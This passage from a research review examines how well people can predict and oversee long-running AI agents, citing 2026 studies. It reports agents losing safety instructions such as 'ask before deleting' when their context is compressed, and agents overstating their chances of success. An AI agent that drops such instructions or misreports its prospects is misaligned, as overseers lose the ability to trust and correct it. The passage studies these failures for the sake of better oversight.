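But the errors probably aren't independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, considers independence a useful starting assumption but not an established law. It finds that agents' runs tend to go either fine or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what makes a run change from one to the other. Agents' own mistakes also make later steps harder. In *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), coding agents working through a series of bugs fixed 58.9% of them when they started each fix from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to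 build on their own earlier changes.

An explanation that is accurate at the start of a task may also stop being true. Agents on long tasks often shorten the record of what they have done to save space, and *The Horizon Gap* warns that this can drop safety instructions that haven't come up for a while. An agent that said it would ask before deleting anything could lose the instruction to ask, and stop asking.

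Even without such failures, later steps depend on information that nobody has at the start. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) used statistical methods to predict the next action at 7,616 points in coding agents' work. The best predictor was the agent's most recent tool output. Predicting what an agent would search for was much harder than predicting which file it would open. An overseer predicting the twentieth step at the start would therefore have to guess the results of the first 19.

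Agents themselves are not good at forecasting how a task will go. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted success 77% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work produced the most realistic estimates.

### Can people predict agents?

Most research on people predicting agents step by step uses games. In *ReShap* (2026), participants see a moment from an Atari game and a readable version of the agent's rules, then predict its next action. *CausalXRL* (2026) randomly assigns people to see explanations or not, and has them predict what will happen a few steps later in a strategy game. Games are convenient because they have fixed rules and the researchers know every possible action. Office work gives an agent far more options, and predicting a few steps covers only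 a small part of a long task.

Studies of more realistic work have mostly tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes, which is easier than predicting them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made errors with no visible sign of failure. They often missed these errors while feeling highly confident, partly because they made only generic checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people reading a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

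Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that, besides watching agents, they set limits before an agent starts and plan the work with it. This may be the most practical way to make agents predictable, because it adds designed structure around a model that has little of its own. If an agent's account has no permission to delete files and the agent can't change that, an overseer can predict that it won't delete any, however long it runs and whatever it says about its plans.
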